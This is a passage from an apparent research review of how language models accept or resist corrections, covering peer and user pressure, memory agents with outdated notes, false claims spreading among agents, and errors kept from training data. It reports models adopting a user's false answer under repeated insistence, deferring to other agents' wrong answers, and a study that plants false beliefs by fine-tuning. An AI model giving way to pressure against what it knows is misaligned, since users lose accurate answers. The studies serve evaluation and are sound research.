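One of their follow-up results allows a fairer comparison because it covers only answers that were initially wrong. When all six peers agreed on a wrong option, the models switched to it 56.8 percent of the time. When all six agreed on the right option, the models switched 51.5 percent of the time. The first figure may understate the influence of a wrong majority, since no switch was possible when the peers picked the model's own wrong answer. Even so, the two rates are much closer than 47.3 and 18.8. The experiment better supports the claim that these models can't tell a right majority from a wrong one than the claim that wrong majorities are far more persuasive. Qwen2.5-7B is the extreme case, adopting the right answer 98.2 percent of the time when the peers were right and abandoning it 95.5 percent of the time when they were wrong.

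Asking models for more thought didn't solve the problem, because it reduced beneficial revision as well as harmful revision. Qu and colleagues added a step in which the model reconsidered its answer in light of the whole conversation. When peers were unanimously wrong, harmful revision fell from 63.9 to 41.2 percent, but when peers were unanimously right, beneficial revision also fell, from 52.7 to 33.4 percent. Models mostly returned to their first answer after the extra step. Step-by-step reasoning cut harmful revision to 36.5 percent but also made models less willing to give up wrong answers. This may be because the reasoning for the first answer stayed in the chat, as it did in Ni's experiment.

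### High acceptance without discrimination

Bare corrections worked much more often in *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) than in Ni's experiment, where bare notes corrected only 23.3 percent of answers when the model's reasoning was in view. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj took questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings, then had a user insist on a false answer until the model adopted it. When the user then offered the true answer without evidence, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters accepted it in 108 of 115 cases (94 percent).

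The models in this experiment could already give the right answer before a user persuaded them to give a wrong one, so they had no reasoning of their own to support the wrong answer. They also tended to defer to the user. In another arm, where the models had answered correctly and the user offered a false correction, only 22 of 115 answers were still right, even though the prompt included a verified passage that contradicted the user's claim. Accepting 108 of 115 corrections is therefore poor evidence that these models recognise a true one. Larger models may respond differently. Under the same kind of pressure, Gemma 4 31B adopted the false answer in 4 percent of eligible cases, compared with 96 percent for Llama 3.2 3B.

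Dutta and colleagues also tested a safeguard that would look successful to a developer who measured only false answers. Whenever a model changed its answer, the software put the question to it again in two fresh conversations with different wordings. If the two answers agreed, the software returned that answer, and otherwise it gave none. Across two models, this reduced the number of persisting false answers from 2 in 200 to none. On a separate set of questions where the user's correction was genuine, it also reduced the number of right answers from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh conversations left out genuine corrections along with misleading pressure.

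### Models that take back their own answers

A model sometimes takes back an answer without any prompting, for instance by naming a politician born in New York and adding that she was in fact born in Chicago. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* counts this as a retraction whether or not the model then finds a right answer. The low retraction rates in that study are more surprising in light of how the researchers built the test sets:

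1. They asked for a person with a given profession and birthplace, or for a child of a given parent. Both kinds of question often draw wrong answers.
2. They collected each model's wrong answers and asked it separately about the people it had named, such as where they were born.
3. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it, so the model had the knowledge to notice the error.
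4. They put the answer into the model's turn, let the model continue writing, and had another model judge whether it took the answer back.

They also included right answers, to catch models that retract too much, and calculated two scores:

recall = wrong answers taken back ÷ all wrong answers

precision = wrong answers taken back ÷ all answers taken back

| Model | Birthplace questions: precision | Birthplace questions: recall | Parent questions: precision | Parent questions: recall |
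|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.91 | 0.53 | not reported | not reported |

The larger Llama took back about twice as large a share of its wrong answers as the smaller one, but each model was tested on its own errors, so the two sets of answers differ. High precision is less impressive on the parent questions. For Olmo2-7B, 1,000 of the 1,209 answers in that set were wrong, so taking back answers at random would give a precision of 0.83.

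Some failures happened because the model stopped writing. Llama-3.1-8B ended its reply right after the name in 74 percent of the birthplace questions. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name, so that the sentence had to continue, recall rose from 0.26 to 0.57. Adding "is" made almost no difference on the parent questions.

To find out what else affects whether a model retracts an answer, the researchers trained linear probes on its activations for right and wrong answers to unrelated trivia questions. When applied to the new answers, the probes predicted poorly which were correct, but predicted much better which ones the model would take back. The researchers call what the probes measure the model's *internal belief* in its answer at that moment. This belief often differed from the answer the same model gave when asked about the person separately.

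They then changed this belief directly, by *steering* the activations at the last token of the answer:

h′ = h ± α · v

Here h is the list of activations in a layer, v is the average for right trivia answers minus the average for wrong ones, and α sets the strength. Subtracting v pushes a model towards treating its answer as wrong, and this made all three smaller models retract more than 70 percent of their answers. Adding v reduced retractions almost to zero. Since v came from trivia questions that involved no retractions, this is good evidence that a model's internal assessment of its answer helps cause retractions.

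Steering makes a model retract more often but doesn't make it better at finding its errors. With "is" added after the name, subtracting the steering vector v gave Llama-3.1-8B a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.50. About half the answers in that set were wrong, so retracting every answer would give about the same precision.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of right and wrong answers worked better, raising recall on the birthplace questions to 0.85 with a precision of 0.78. The probes also separated right answers from wrong ones better, which suggests that the training improved the model's assessment and not just its phrasing. But the model also took back more of its right answers. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these scores imply that the share it took back rose from about 3 to 24 percent. This is the same trade-off between beneficial and harmful revision, though here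 no user or peers were involved.

Spontaneous retraction is the only case in this section where the original source withdraws its claim. The researchers who studied it didn't continue the conversations to see whether the retracted answer still affected later answers. The experiment by Dutta and colleagues comes closest to testing this, because a model that accepts a user's false answer also gives up its own correct one. When they asked again in the same conversation, Qwen 3.5 4B went back to its original answer in 185 of 199 cases, but Llama 3.2 3B did so in only 24 of 300. A model's change of answer may therefore last for only one turn. But the original answers also came from training, so their return doesn't show that the earlier turn still influenced the model.

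### Replacing the error in the model's text

Software can also change the model's turn instead of adding a correction below it. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026, *From Architecture to Output*) tested what happens to the rest of an answer when its first false statement is replaced. They asked three models 200 obscure factual questions and kept 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to at least one further claim. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted either the right fact or a different wrong one, and let the model continue.

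With the right fact in place, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent, excluding the few cases where the model refused to continue. The model had not corrected itself in any of the 111 original answers.

Two controls contradict the idea that the first mistake had kept the models from using what they knew. When Sadi and colleagues asked for each fact on its own, the models got only 2 of the 111 right. A different wrong fact also worked about as well as the right one. Among the 97 answers where the model continued in both versions, 45 percent contained a later error after the right fact and 39 percent after the wrong one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

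Sadi and colleagues suggest that any replacement may interrupt a chain of claims built on the first error, or that the model made up some later claims independently of that error and the new text happened not to trigger them. Their selection of answers probably contributed too, because they kept only answers that elaborated on an error, and almost any change to such text could be expected to reduce errors on average. A control that reworded the original wrong fact without changing its meaning would show how much of the fall came from this selection.

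The experiment didn't include an appended correction, so it can't show whether appending one works better than replacing the error and regenerating the rest. The two methods do leave different text in the context. If an answer names the wrong founder of a company and then describes that person's career, an appended correction of the name leaves the career description in place. Replacing the name and regenerating the rest removes both, but a model that lacks information about the right founder can then generate false details about them.

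Dutta and colleagues provide some evidence on which part of an earlier exchange matters. They took 126 cases in which one of five small models had adopted the user's false answer, edited the conversation, then asked the question again and told the model to disregard any earlier claims.

| What remained of the conversation | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Everything | 54% |
| Everything, with the user's last push replaced by neutral text | 62% |
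| Everything except the last push and the model's false answer | 76% |
| Nothing | 90% |

Neutralising the user's last message gained 8 points, and deleting that exchange along with the model's false answer gained another 14. Shnaidman's experiment with repeated pushes couldn't separate the user's influence from that of the model's own wrong answers, but these figures suggest that both contribute. The figures are averages across models that differed widely, and Llama 3.2 3B accounts for most of the gain from clearing the conversation. In a later run with tighter controls, it answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases with the full conversation and in 42 when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement remained. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in that run showed no clear benefit.

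## Agents with stored memories and groups of agents

In most of the experiments so far, a claim and its correction sat in the same prompt. An assistant that talks to someone for months can't keep every conversation in its context, so the software around the model keeps a *memory store*, a searchable collection of notes. It works in a loop:

1. After a conversation, a model writes notes such as "The user lives in Leeds", and the software saves them.
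2. When a new message arrives, the software searches for the notes that are most similar to it in meaning.
3. It copies the best matches into the context, and the model answers from those notes and the message.

Suppose a user says in January that she lives in Leeds. In June she mentions that the broadband in her new flat in Cardiff isn't working yet, and in July she asks for a dentist near her home. The January note is about where she lives, so it may match her question better than the June note about broadband.

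| Notes retrieved | Best response | What a dentist in Leeds would show |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A dentist in Cardiff | The model had the new fact and didn't act on it |
| Leeds only | A dentist in Leeds | The model used the only information it had |
| Cardiff only | A dentist in Cardiff | The model disregarded its context |
| Neither | Ask where she lives | The model guessed |

An experimenter who sees only the final answer can't tell the first two rows apart, and would count a failed search as a failure to accept new information. But memory tests cover conditions that a single prompt usually doesn't, since time passes between the two statements, the agent has to act, and the old claim can survive in several places. For example, the store might also contain a note that she commutes from Leeds station. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a note like this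 can stay active after the software has removed the conversation it came from.

If a stored note says that a user lives in Leeds, and this was true in January but the user has since moved, the new address is an update. Most memory studies use updates, and few involve someone taking back a false statement.

### Noticing that a memory is out of date

For *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 400 scenarios like the one about the dentist, and experts checked each one. In each scenario, a later remark makes an earlier one outdated, but the user never says that anything has changed, so the test is harder than following a stated correction. The researchers placed both remarks among up to 150,000 tokens of other conversations.

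In some scenarios, both remarks are about the same thing, such as living in Seattle and later arranging utilities for a flat in Portland. In others, the change has a knock-on effect, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Each scenario comes with three questions, 1,200 in all:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds: "does the user still commute by cycling?"
- A loaded question takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a maintenance plan because the user cycles every day.
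- An ordinary request mentions neither remark but depends on the new one, such as asking for a commuting plan for the week.

The table shows the percentage of good responses. LightMem and Mem0 are memory systems that used GPT-4o-mini to answer, while the other models received the conversations directly.

| System | Direct: same topic | Direct: knock-on | Loaded: same topic | Loaded: knock-on | Ordinary: same topic | Ordinary: knock-on | Overall |
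|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
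| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Chao and colleagues' main finding is that models that recognise a memory is outdated don't always act on the new fact. Qwen3.5-27B gave a good response to 76 percent of the direct questions about a single topic, but to only 39 percent of the ordinary requests. Only the direct questions identify the belief to check, so some of the gap may come from models that never connected the broken leg with the commute, rather than from models that made the connection and ignored it. Models were also much better at finding contradictions between passages when asked to look for them.

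Almost every system did poorly on loaded questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92 to 30 percent on the same scenarios, and most others scored close to zero. Accepting the premise can be reasonable, because it is the most recent statement in the context, and someone who asks about maintaining a bike they ride every day may have recovered from the broken leg. But a careful assistant would at least mention the injury before drawing up the plan.

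The researchers also checked what LightMem had retrieved, which helps to separate the first two rows of the dentist table. Retrieval failures are common, but they explain only a minority of the wrong answers. For direct questions, LightMem included the new evidence among its 20 retrieved notes in 77.5 percent of cases, and still answered 56.1 percent of those wrong. Combined with its average score of 37 percent on direct questions, these figures imply that about two thirds of its failures happened after it had retrieved the new evidence. For loaded questions, it failed in 99 percent of the cases where it had retrieved the new evidence.

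### Settling the conflict when the memory is written

LightMem had an earlier opportunity to notice the conflict, when it saved the new note. The old evidence was among the three most similar notes in 60.5 percent of cases, yet the system judged that only 3.3 percent of those old notes needed an update. Both versions then stayed in the store. Chao and colleagues built a prototype called CUPMEM that settles the matter at this point:

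1. It extracts possible changes from each new conversation and looks for stored notes that they could affect, including notes on other topics. A move to another city, for example, triggers a check of the user's commute.
2. A language model decides whether each of these notes still holds, is outdated, has a replacement or is now uncertain.
3. When a question arrives, the system treats only the active notes as current facts. Outdated notes serve as history, and an uncertain one can't be used as a premise.

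The "uncertain" status is what a pure retraction calls for.

With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, CUPMEM raised overall accuracy from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2. The gain was largest for loaded questions, where CUPMEM scored 78 percent on single-topic scenarios and 75 percent on knock-on ones. Its scores on ordinary requests were 32 and 43 percent, well below Gemini's 71 and 55. The prototype is good at rejecting an outdated premise that the user states, but it often fails to use the new fact when giving everyday advice. The same researchers designed the prototype and the benchmark. They fixed CUPMEM's categories before testing it, but a test on someone else's scenarios would be more convincing.

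### Corrections that an agent never looks up

A memory note can include a link to the record it came from, so that an agent can check whether the record still stands. Checking takes time, and an agent with many notes can check only a few. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), the agents had six notes and a *verification budget* of two:

1. One note told the agent that a targeted discount had lost customers and that nobody should use it again.
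2. A newer record later withdrew this prohibition, but the note stayed as it was.
3. The agent chose two notes to check. For each, the archive returned the original record, along with any newer record that had replaced it.
4. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting, and the agent had to choose one of five actions.

Nakayashiki compared agents that could use both checks freely with agents for which the software assigned one check to the discount note. In a second scenario, the outdated note ruled out a supplier because of unreliable deliveries. A corrected measurement superseded the discount record, and newer delivery data superseded the supplier record, so the first scenario is roughly a correction and the second an update.

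| Test | Decision fits the current record, agent chooses both checks | Decision fits the current record, one check assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Discount, new wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Supplier | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Supplier, after fixing an inconsistent deadline | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Discount, ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

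The agents almost never ignored a correction they had seen. In the first test, 32 agents chose to check the discount note, and all 32 made a decision that fitted the newer record. Only 2 of the 118 agents that checked other notes did so. All 116 decisions based on the outdated note therefore came from agents that hadn't seen the correction. Scoring only the decisions would have made these models appear to resist corrections. When the record confirmed the note, assigning the check changed almost nothing, so the act of checking doesn't explain the effect.

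The prohibition seems to have discouraged checking. Agents checked the note 20.1 percent of the time with the prohibition and 66.9 percent of the time when Nakayashiki replaced it with neutral text. Skipping the note may still have been a reasonable use of the budget, because the experiment doesn't show how often such prohibitions become outdated in practice. With four checks for six notes, agents checked the discount note 88.7 percent of the time.

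The assigned check relied on the experimenter knowing which note was outdated, so a working product couldn't use it. A one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the possible actions nearly matched its result without that knowledge. In a store with three such notes, decisions that fitted the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. An instruction to prefer the oldest notes had no effect, and showing the date of each note's latest record made no clear difference. The successful instruction had an advantage, though, because the outdated note prohibited the action that the situation made tempting.

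### Claims that pass from one agent to another

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's context. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the evidence it needed to answer a question and varied whether it also saw another agent's answer. Of 2,667 questions that models answered correctly without the message, they got 297 (11 percent) wrong with it. The rate reached 32 percent for one combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined, the model had copied the other agent's specific wrong answer. Describing the message as unverified output from a software tool made no detectable difference, even though source names influenced models' choices between conflicting tables. Letting the model answer before it saw the message didn't protect correct answers either.

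*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed false claims through small groups. Each of the 540 claims involved something invented, such as a fitness band that Xiaomi never made. One agent in a group of six promoted the claim, and the other five had no instructions to favour it. In each of ten rounds, every agent did the following:

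1. It searched a simulated web and read the top three results.
2. It read its neighbours' messages and its own private notes, then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain.
3. It updated its notes. If it had accepted the claim, it also published an article that other agents could find.

When asked about the claims directly, the models accepted between 0 and 9 percent of them. After ten rounds, average acceptance ranged from 35 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5 percent for Qwen3-32B. Four Qwen models accepted 82 percent of the claims that contradict a definition or a law of physics. Accepting a plausible new product can be reasonable when every source that mentions it says it exists, but that reasoning doesn't justify accepting these claims.

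After the promoter left, acceptance of the claim stayed within 0.8 percentage points of its earlier level over the remaining rounds in groups of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody had retracted the claim, so the agents had no new reason to change their minds, and the result doesn't show whether acceptance would persist after a correction.

To find out how the claim spread, Yu and colleagues ran groups of Qwen3-8B with only some of the channels.

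| Channels available | Agents accepting the claim |
|---|---|
| Private notes only | 6.6% |
| Messages only | 27.5% |
| Messages and private notes | 29.8% |
| Web articles only | 85.0% |
| Web articles and private notes | 86.0% |
| All three | 84.4% |

The shared articles accounted for most of the effect. Private notes added one or two points when combined with either of the other channels. The low figure for notes alone is weak evidence that notes matter little, because those agents had received no messages or articles to take notes on. Notes might matter more after a correction, since an agent could keep its old conclusion in them, but the researchers didn't remove individual channels in the tests with corrections.

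A claim can also keep circulating in text that doesn't endorse it. In Liu's article-writing experiment, some runs fed the models' articles back to them, while others substituted outside material of the same length. After five rounds, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim in the runs with feedback, compared with 85 in the runs without. Yet only 14 endorsed it, down from 22. A typical article attributed the claim to others: "Most community posts place the event in Houston." The event was a NASA briefing in Washington, and a later writer can take the wrong city from a sentence like this even though it only reports what others say. Six of the seven additional articles with the false claim came from one model, Kimi-K2.6, so the increase may not hold for models in general.

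### Corrections before and after a claim has spread

Yu and colleagues also tested four ways of limiting false beliefs in groups of Qwen3-8B agents. The promoter left halfway through, and the table shows acceptance of the false beliefs at the end.

| Measure | In force from | Addresses the specific claim | Agents accepting the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 84.4% |
| Reminder to judge independently | The start | No | 79.7% |
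| "Official source" label on genuine web pages | The start | No | 83.4% |
| One article refuting the claim | Round 6 | Yes | 57.1% |
| Notice to every agent that the claim is false | Round 6 | Yes | 27.8% |

The later measures worked better, but this doesn't show that waiting is better. Both early measures were general precautions, and both late ones addressed the claim itself, so the design can't separate the effect of timing from that of content. Sending the same notice to some groups before the claim appeared and to others afterwards would isolate the effect of timing.

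The two corrections also reached the agents differently. The article competed with articles supporting the claim, and an agent saw it only if it ranked among the top three search results. The platform sent the notice directly to every agent. Some of the 29-point gap between the two corrections may therefore come from agents that never saw the article, just as some agents never checked the discount note.

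After the notice, 27.8 percent of the agents still accepted the claim. Failed searches can't explain this, because the notice had reached all of them. For 10.9 percent of the claims, all five agents still accepted the claim, compared with 81.5 percent when no countermeasure was used. The agents were still exchanging messages and finding the old articles, so the notice was one short text against several longer ones. The researchers tested corrections only on this 8-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether a stronger model would have done better.

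False beliefs also affected what agents recommended. After the ten rounds, the researchers asked each agent for three recommendations in the invented item's category, such as fitness bands. Qwen3-8B included the invented item 62.6 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 15.3 percent. But these agents had received no correction, so nobody knows whether an agent that accepts the notice also stops recommending the fitness band.

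### Deleting a memory or correcting it

The experiments on single prompts gave a mechanistic reason to remove old text, because a model can still draw on any words that remain in its context. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) is the closest test of this idea on memory notes. A model answered questions from about ten notes, some of them outdated. Vinayaka compared three versions of the notes: all of them without labels, all of them with labels showing which were current, and only the current ones.

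When the labels were correct, showing GPT-4o-mini all the notes with their labels raised its score by 15.7 percentage points over unlabelled notes, and leaving out the outdated notes raised it by 18.6 points. Labelling therefore gave most of the benefit of deletion. Arranging all the notes under headings raised the score by less than one point.

In practice, software has to work out which notes are current, and it makes mistakes. When Vinayaka corrupted the labels so that only 61 percent were right, labelling did 11.8 points worse than leaving the notes unlabelled, and deletion did 9.8 points worse. If a current note is mistaken for an outdated one, deletion removes information the model could have used, and labelling steers the model away from it even though the note is still there to read.

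How much filtering helps also depends on the kind of mistake the software makes. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Vinayaka made the software either delete current notes or keep outdated ones. At the lower of two error rates, filtering still gained 18.0 points when the software kept outdated notes, but only 4.7 when it deleted current ones. The AMA memory system is cautious about deleting notes. Its instructions, printed in *AMA* (2026), are to update a note when new information contradicts it, but to delete one only at the user's explicit request.

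Gong and colleagues found a similar trade-off for messages between agents. On a task that involved writing database queries, removing the other agent's message improved performance by 10.9 points when the message was wrong. Removing correct messages lowered performance by between 20.7 and 25.4 points across their tasks. If software removed suspicious messages from the database task, about 66 percent of the messages it removed would have to be wrong to keep overall performance from falling. In a separate comparison, pointing out where the message went wrong helped more than a general warning, but pointing to the wrong place didn't help.

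In Vinayaka's study, "deleting" an outdated note meant leaving it out of the prompt. The software could still bring the note back for a question about the past, such as where the user lived in January, which permanent deletion would make unanswerable. The study therefore compares hiding an outdated note with labelling it, and the outdated notes had once been true. None of the studies here compares permanently deleting a false memory with adding a correction to it.

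Permanent deletion is also hard. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something, each in a long dialogue. Every dialogue had a matching version without the requests, so a system earned no credit for forgetting something it had never stored. To pass, a system had to withhold the information even when a question tried to trick it into revealing it, and had to keep its unrelated memories. No system passed on more than two of the 135 requests (1.5 percent). Some systems left the information accessible, and others deleted far more than the user had asked.

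A user can ask an assistant to forget a correct address, so these requests to forget are not retractions. The benchmark also includes requests to replace a fact with a new value. The correct answers differ between the two kinds of request, so comparing their scores wouldn't show whether replacing a given memory works better than deleting it.

A deleted claim can also survive in later text that the agent based on it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that models failed to delete information on request even when they said they had forgotten it. Removing only the messages that matched the request wasn't enough, because later messages that depended on them still contained the information. Ohrimenko's remedy records which messages depend on which, so that the software can remove them together. In the example of the user who moved, deleting "The user lives in Leeds"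 would leave the note about her commute from Leeds station, and an assistant could still plan her journey to work from there.

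## When the correction was in the training data and not in the prompt

Suppose the county publishes a leaflet that gives the toll on the Tarrow Bridge as 2 pounds, and three weeks later posts an erratum on a separate web page. A developer then trains a model on web text, and a driver asks that model for the toll with nothing else in the context. The model can't compare the leaflet with the erratum, because training adjusts its parameters and leaves it no copy of the text to read.

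The model may have learned from the leaflet, the erratum, both or neither. If it answers 2 pounds, it may have learned the correction and failed to use it, or the erratum may never have been in its training data. In most of the prompt experiments, the correction was in the prompt, so the experimenter knew that the model had it. Those experiments measure how a model treats a correction it was given, so they can't be used to predict how often it will repeat an error it learned in training.

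Even a single page with both statements may teach the error. In training, a model predicts each token of a document from the tokens before it, and its parameters change to reduce the loss

L = −Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens in the document)

A language model is trained to predict all the text on a page, including a false sentence that the page later corrects. If the page reads "The toll is 2 pounds. Correction: the toll is 3 pounds", training makes "2" more probable after the first "the toll is" and "3" more probable after the one that follows "Correction". A driver who asks the model "What is the toll?" doesn't use the word "Correction", so the model could give either figure.

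### Corrected laws

The European Union corrects mistakes in its laws by publishing *corrigenda*, notices that give the right wording, but leaves the original publication unchanged. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) checked whether such corrections reach public training datasets. In EurlexResources, a collection of EU legal texts, 1,989 of the 2,082 errors that Gracia could test (95.5 percent) remained uncorrected. For example, the dataset's French text of one directive still requires employers to keep records for at least one year, although the corrected minimum is two.

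Using a method fixed in advance, Gracia then wrote 59 questions about serious corrections and put them to five models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, without giving them any documents. The models gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version in 167 of the 295 answers, and in one more the model said it didn't know. They gave the erroneous version in 57 of the other 127 answers (45 percent). The 95 percent interval is wide, at 31 to 60 percent, because all five models answered the same questions.

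| What the correction changed | Answers giving one of the two versions | Erroneous version |
|---|---|---|
| The scope of a rule | 77 | 41 (53%) |
| A value, authority, cross-reference or meaning | 50 | 16 (32%) |

A model that guessed between the two versions would be wrong half the time, so the overall result is compatible with guessing. The study also has no control questions about passages that were never corrected, so it doesn't show how often these models get EU law wrong anyway. Nor does a right answer show that a model learned from a corrigendum, because each correction applied to only one language version of a law, and the other versions presumably had the right wording from the start. The model could have learned the answer from the German text instead.

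Gracia also compared a legal language model, trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources, with the general model it came from. The legal model preferred the erroneous passage in 53.0 percent of pairs and the general model did in 54.6 percent, so the study doesn't show that the five models' errors came from this dataset. The study is also weaker because a single AI model, Claude, wrote the questions and judged the answers, and a person reviewed only a few examples.

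In a second test, the same five models were given the erroneous and corrected passages side by side and had to identify which one applies. This is the most useful part for comparing training with prompts.

| What the prompt contained | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages | 53.4% |
| The passages and the name of the law | 53.4% |
| The passages, the name, and a date and label for each ("original text" or "corrigendum") | 92.9% |

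Naming the law made no difference, though it should have helped a model that had learned which wording was in force. Without labels, the four larger models chose the second passage 82 to 95 percent of the time, and they chose the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. With labels, they chose the corrected version 99 to 100 percent of the time, while Mistral 7B, the smallest model, did so 65 percent of the time.

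Gracia acknowledges that the labels make the task easy because they reveal which passage is the correction, but a well-marked correction in a prompt looks the same. A developer who tested the larger models only with labelled corrections would find almost no errors, yet the same models often give the outdated wording when a user asks without providing documents.

### Retracted papers

Scientific journals retract papers, but copies and citations remain. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a training dataset of scientific papers, contains about 12,200 retracted ones. For 79 percent of these, nothing in the dataset mentions the retraction.

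*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model takes retractions into account when judging research. The study used 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Most had been retracted, and the rest had corrections or other published concerns. In September 2024, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to rate the quality of the research. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error, and 73 percent of the papers received an average rating between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

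The model's training data ended in October 2023, and only eight of the papers first drew serious concerns after that date. But the request didn't mention retractions, so the result doesn't show whether the model had never learned of them or had learned of them but didn't mention them.

In a follow-up, researchers asked the model directly about 61 claims from the retracted papers, ten times each. The model called the claim true in 44 percent of its answers and false in 1 percent. About two thirds of the answers were positive, counting those that called a claim partly true or consistent with research. Some of the positive answers may be right, since a retracted claim can still be true. One clear error concerned a claim about the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil behind that claim was a forgery, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

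The model consistently doubted five of the claims, three of them about COVID-19. A likely reason is that many other documents dispute those claims, so the model could have learned to doubt them without learning of the retractions.

GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, but later tests found similar problems. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models without internet access directly whether 161 of the retracted papers had been retracted. GPT-OSS 120B correctly identified 18 percent, Gemma 3 27B 16 percent and DeepSeek R1 70B 12 percent. All three recognised the same 14 papers, whereas independent guesses at those rates would agree on fewer than one, so the models had learned something about which papers were retracted. They wrongly called only about 0.1 percent of ordinary papers retracted.

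These rates may understate what the models had learned in training, because the models were prompted to answer "from its title and abstract". They often replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction, which suggests that they relied on the prompt and not on their parametric knowledge.

Chatbots can also learn that an author has many retractions without learning which papers were retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of papers. The list mixed retracted and valid papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt with papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, but only about 4.5 percent of the other authors' papers.

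Access to the web doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025, including some that search for sources. Each tool was asked five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The best, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight papers, while three tools designed for research did so for none. As with the memory systems, we can't tell from these scores whether the search failed to find a retraction notice or the model found it and ignored it.

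*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek on questions based on retracted stem-cell papers. Out of 93 answers from each model, 74 of ChatGPT's relied on retracted work, compared with 53 of Grok's and one of DeepSeek's. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek's count may be low because it didn't find the retracted papers.

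### Retraction notices in the prompt

None of these studies systematically placed a retraction notice next to the paper and asked about its findings, but two did something similar by accident. In the 2026 study, three of the ordinary papers had titles that began with "RETRACTED:". When the prompt included the full text, the three models recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases, a far higher rate than for papers without the label. In the 2024 test, GPT-4o-mini received two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract and gave them average ratings of 1.01 and 1.13, where 1 is the lowest of four quality levels. But a notice contains no research to rate, so those scores don't show how much the retraction itself affected the ratings.

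As with contradictions between passages, a model may not mention a notice unless someone asks about it. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* describes informal tests with uploaded PDFs in which models often missed even a bold "RETRACTED" stamp unless the user asked whether the paper had been retracted. When a model did report the stamp after being asked, the software must have included it in the model's input.

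### Challenging a learned claim

A user can also try to correct an error from training by challenging it in the prompt. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared challenges to false claims that a model had learned with challenges to the same claims in a prompt:

1. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.
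2. They gave an untrained copy the same claim in a system prompt, choosing the most convincing of 20 versions.
3. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles.
4. In a separate test, another model argued against the claim for four turns.

Before the challenges, both models used the false claim in related tasks. The instruction in step 3 reduced the trained model's belief in the claim only slightly, but reduced the prompted model's substantially. The trained model usually kept the claim through the debate, while the prompted model often gave it up. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were easy to overturn even after training.

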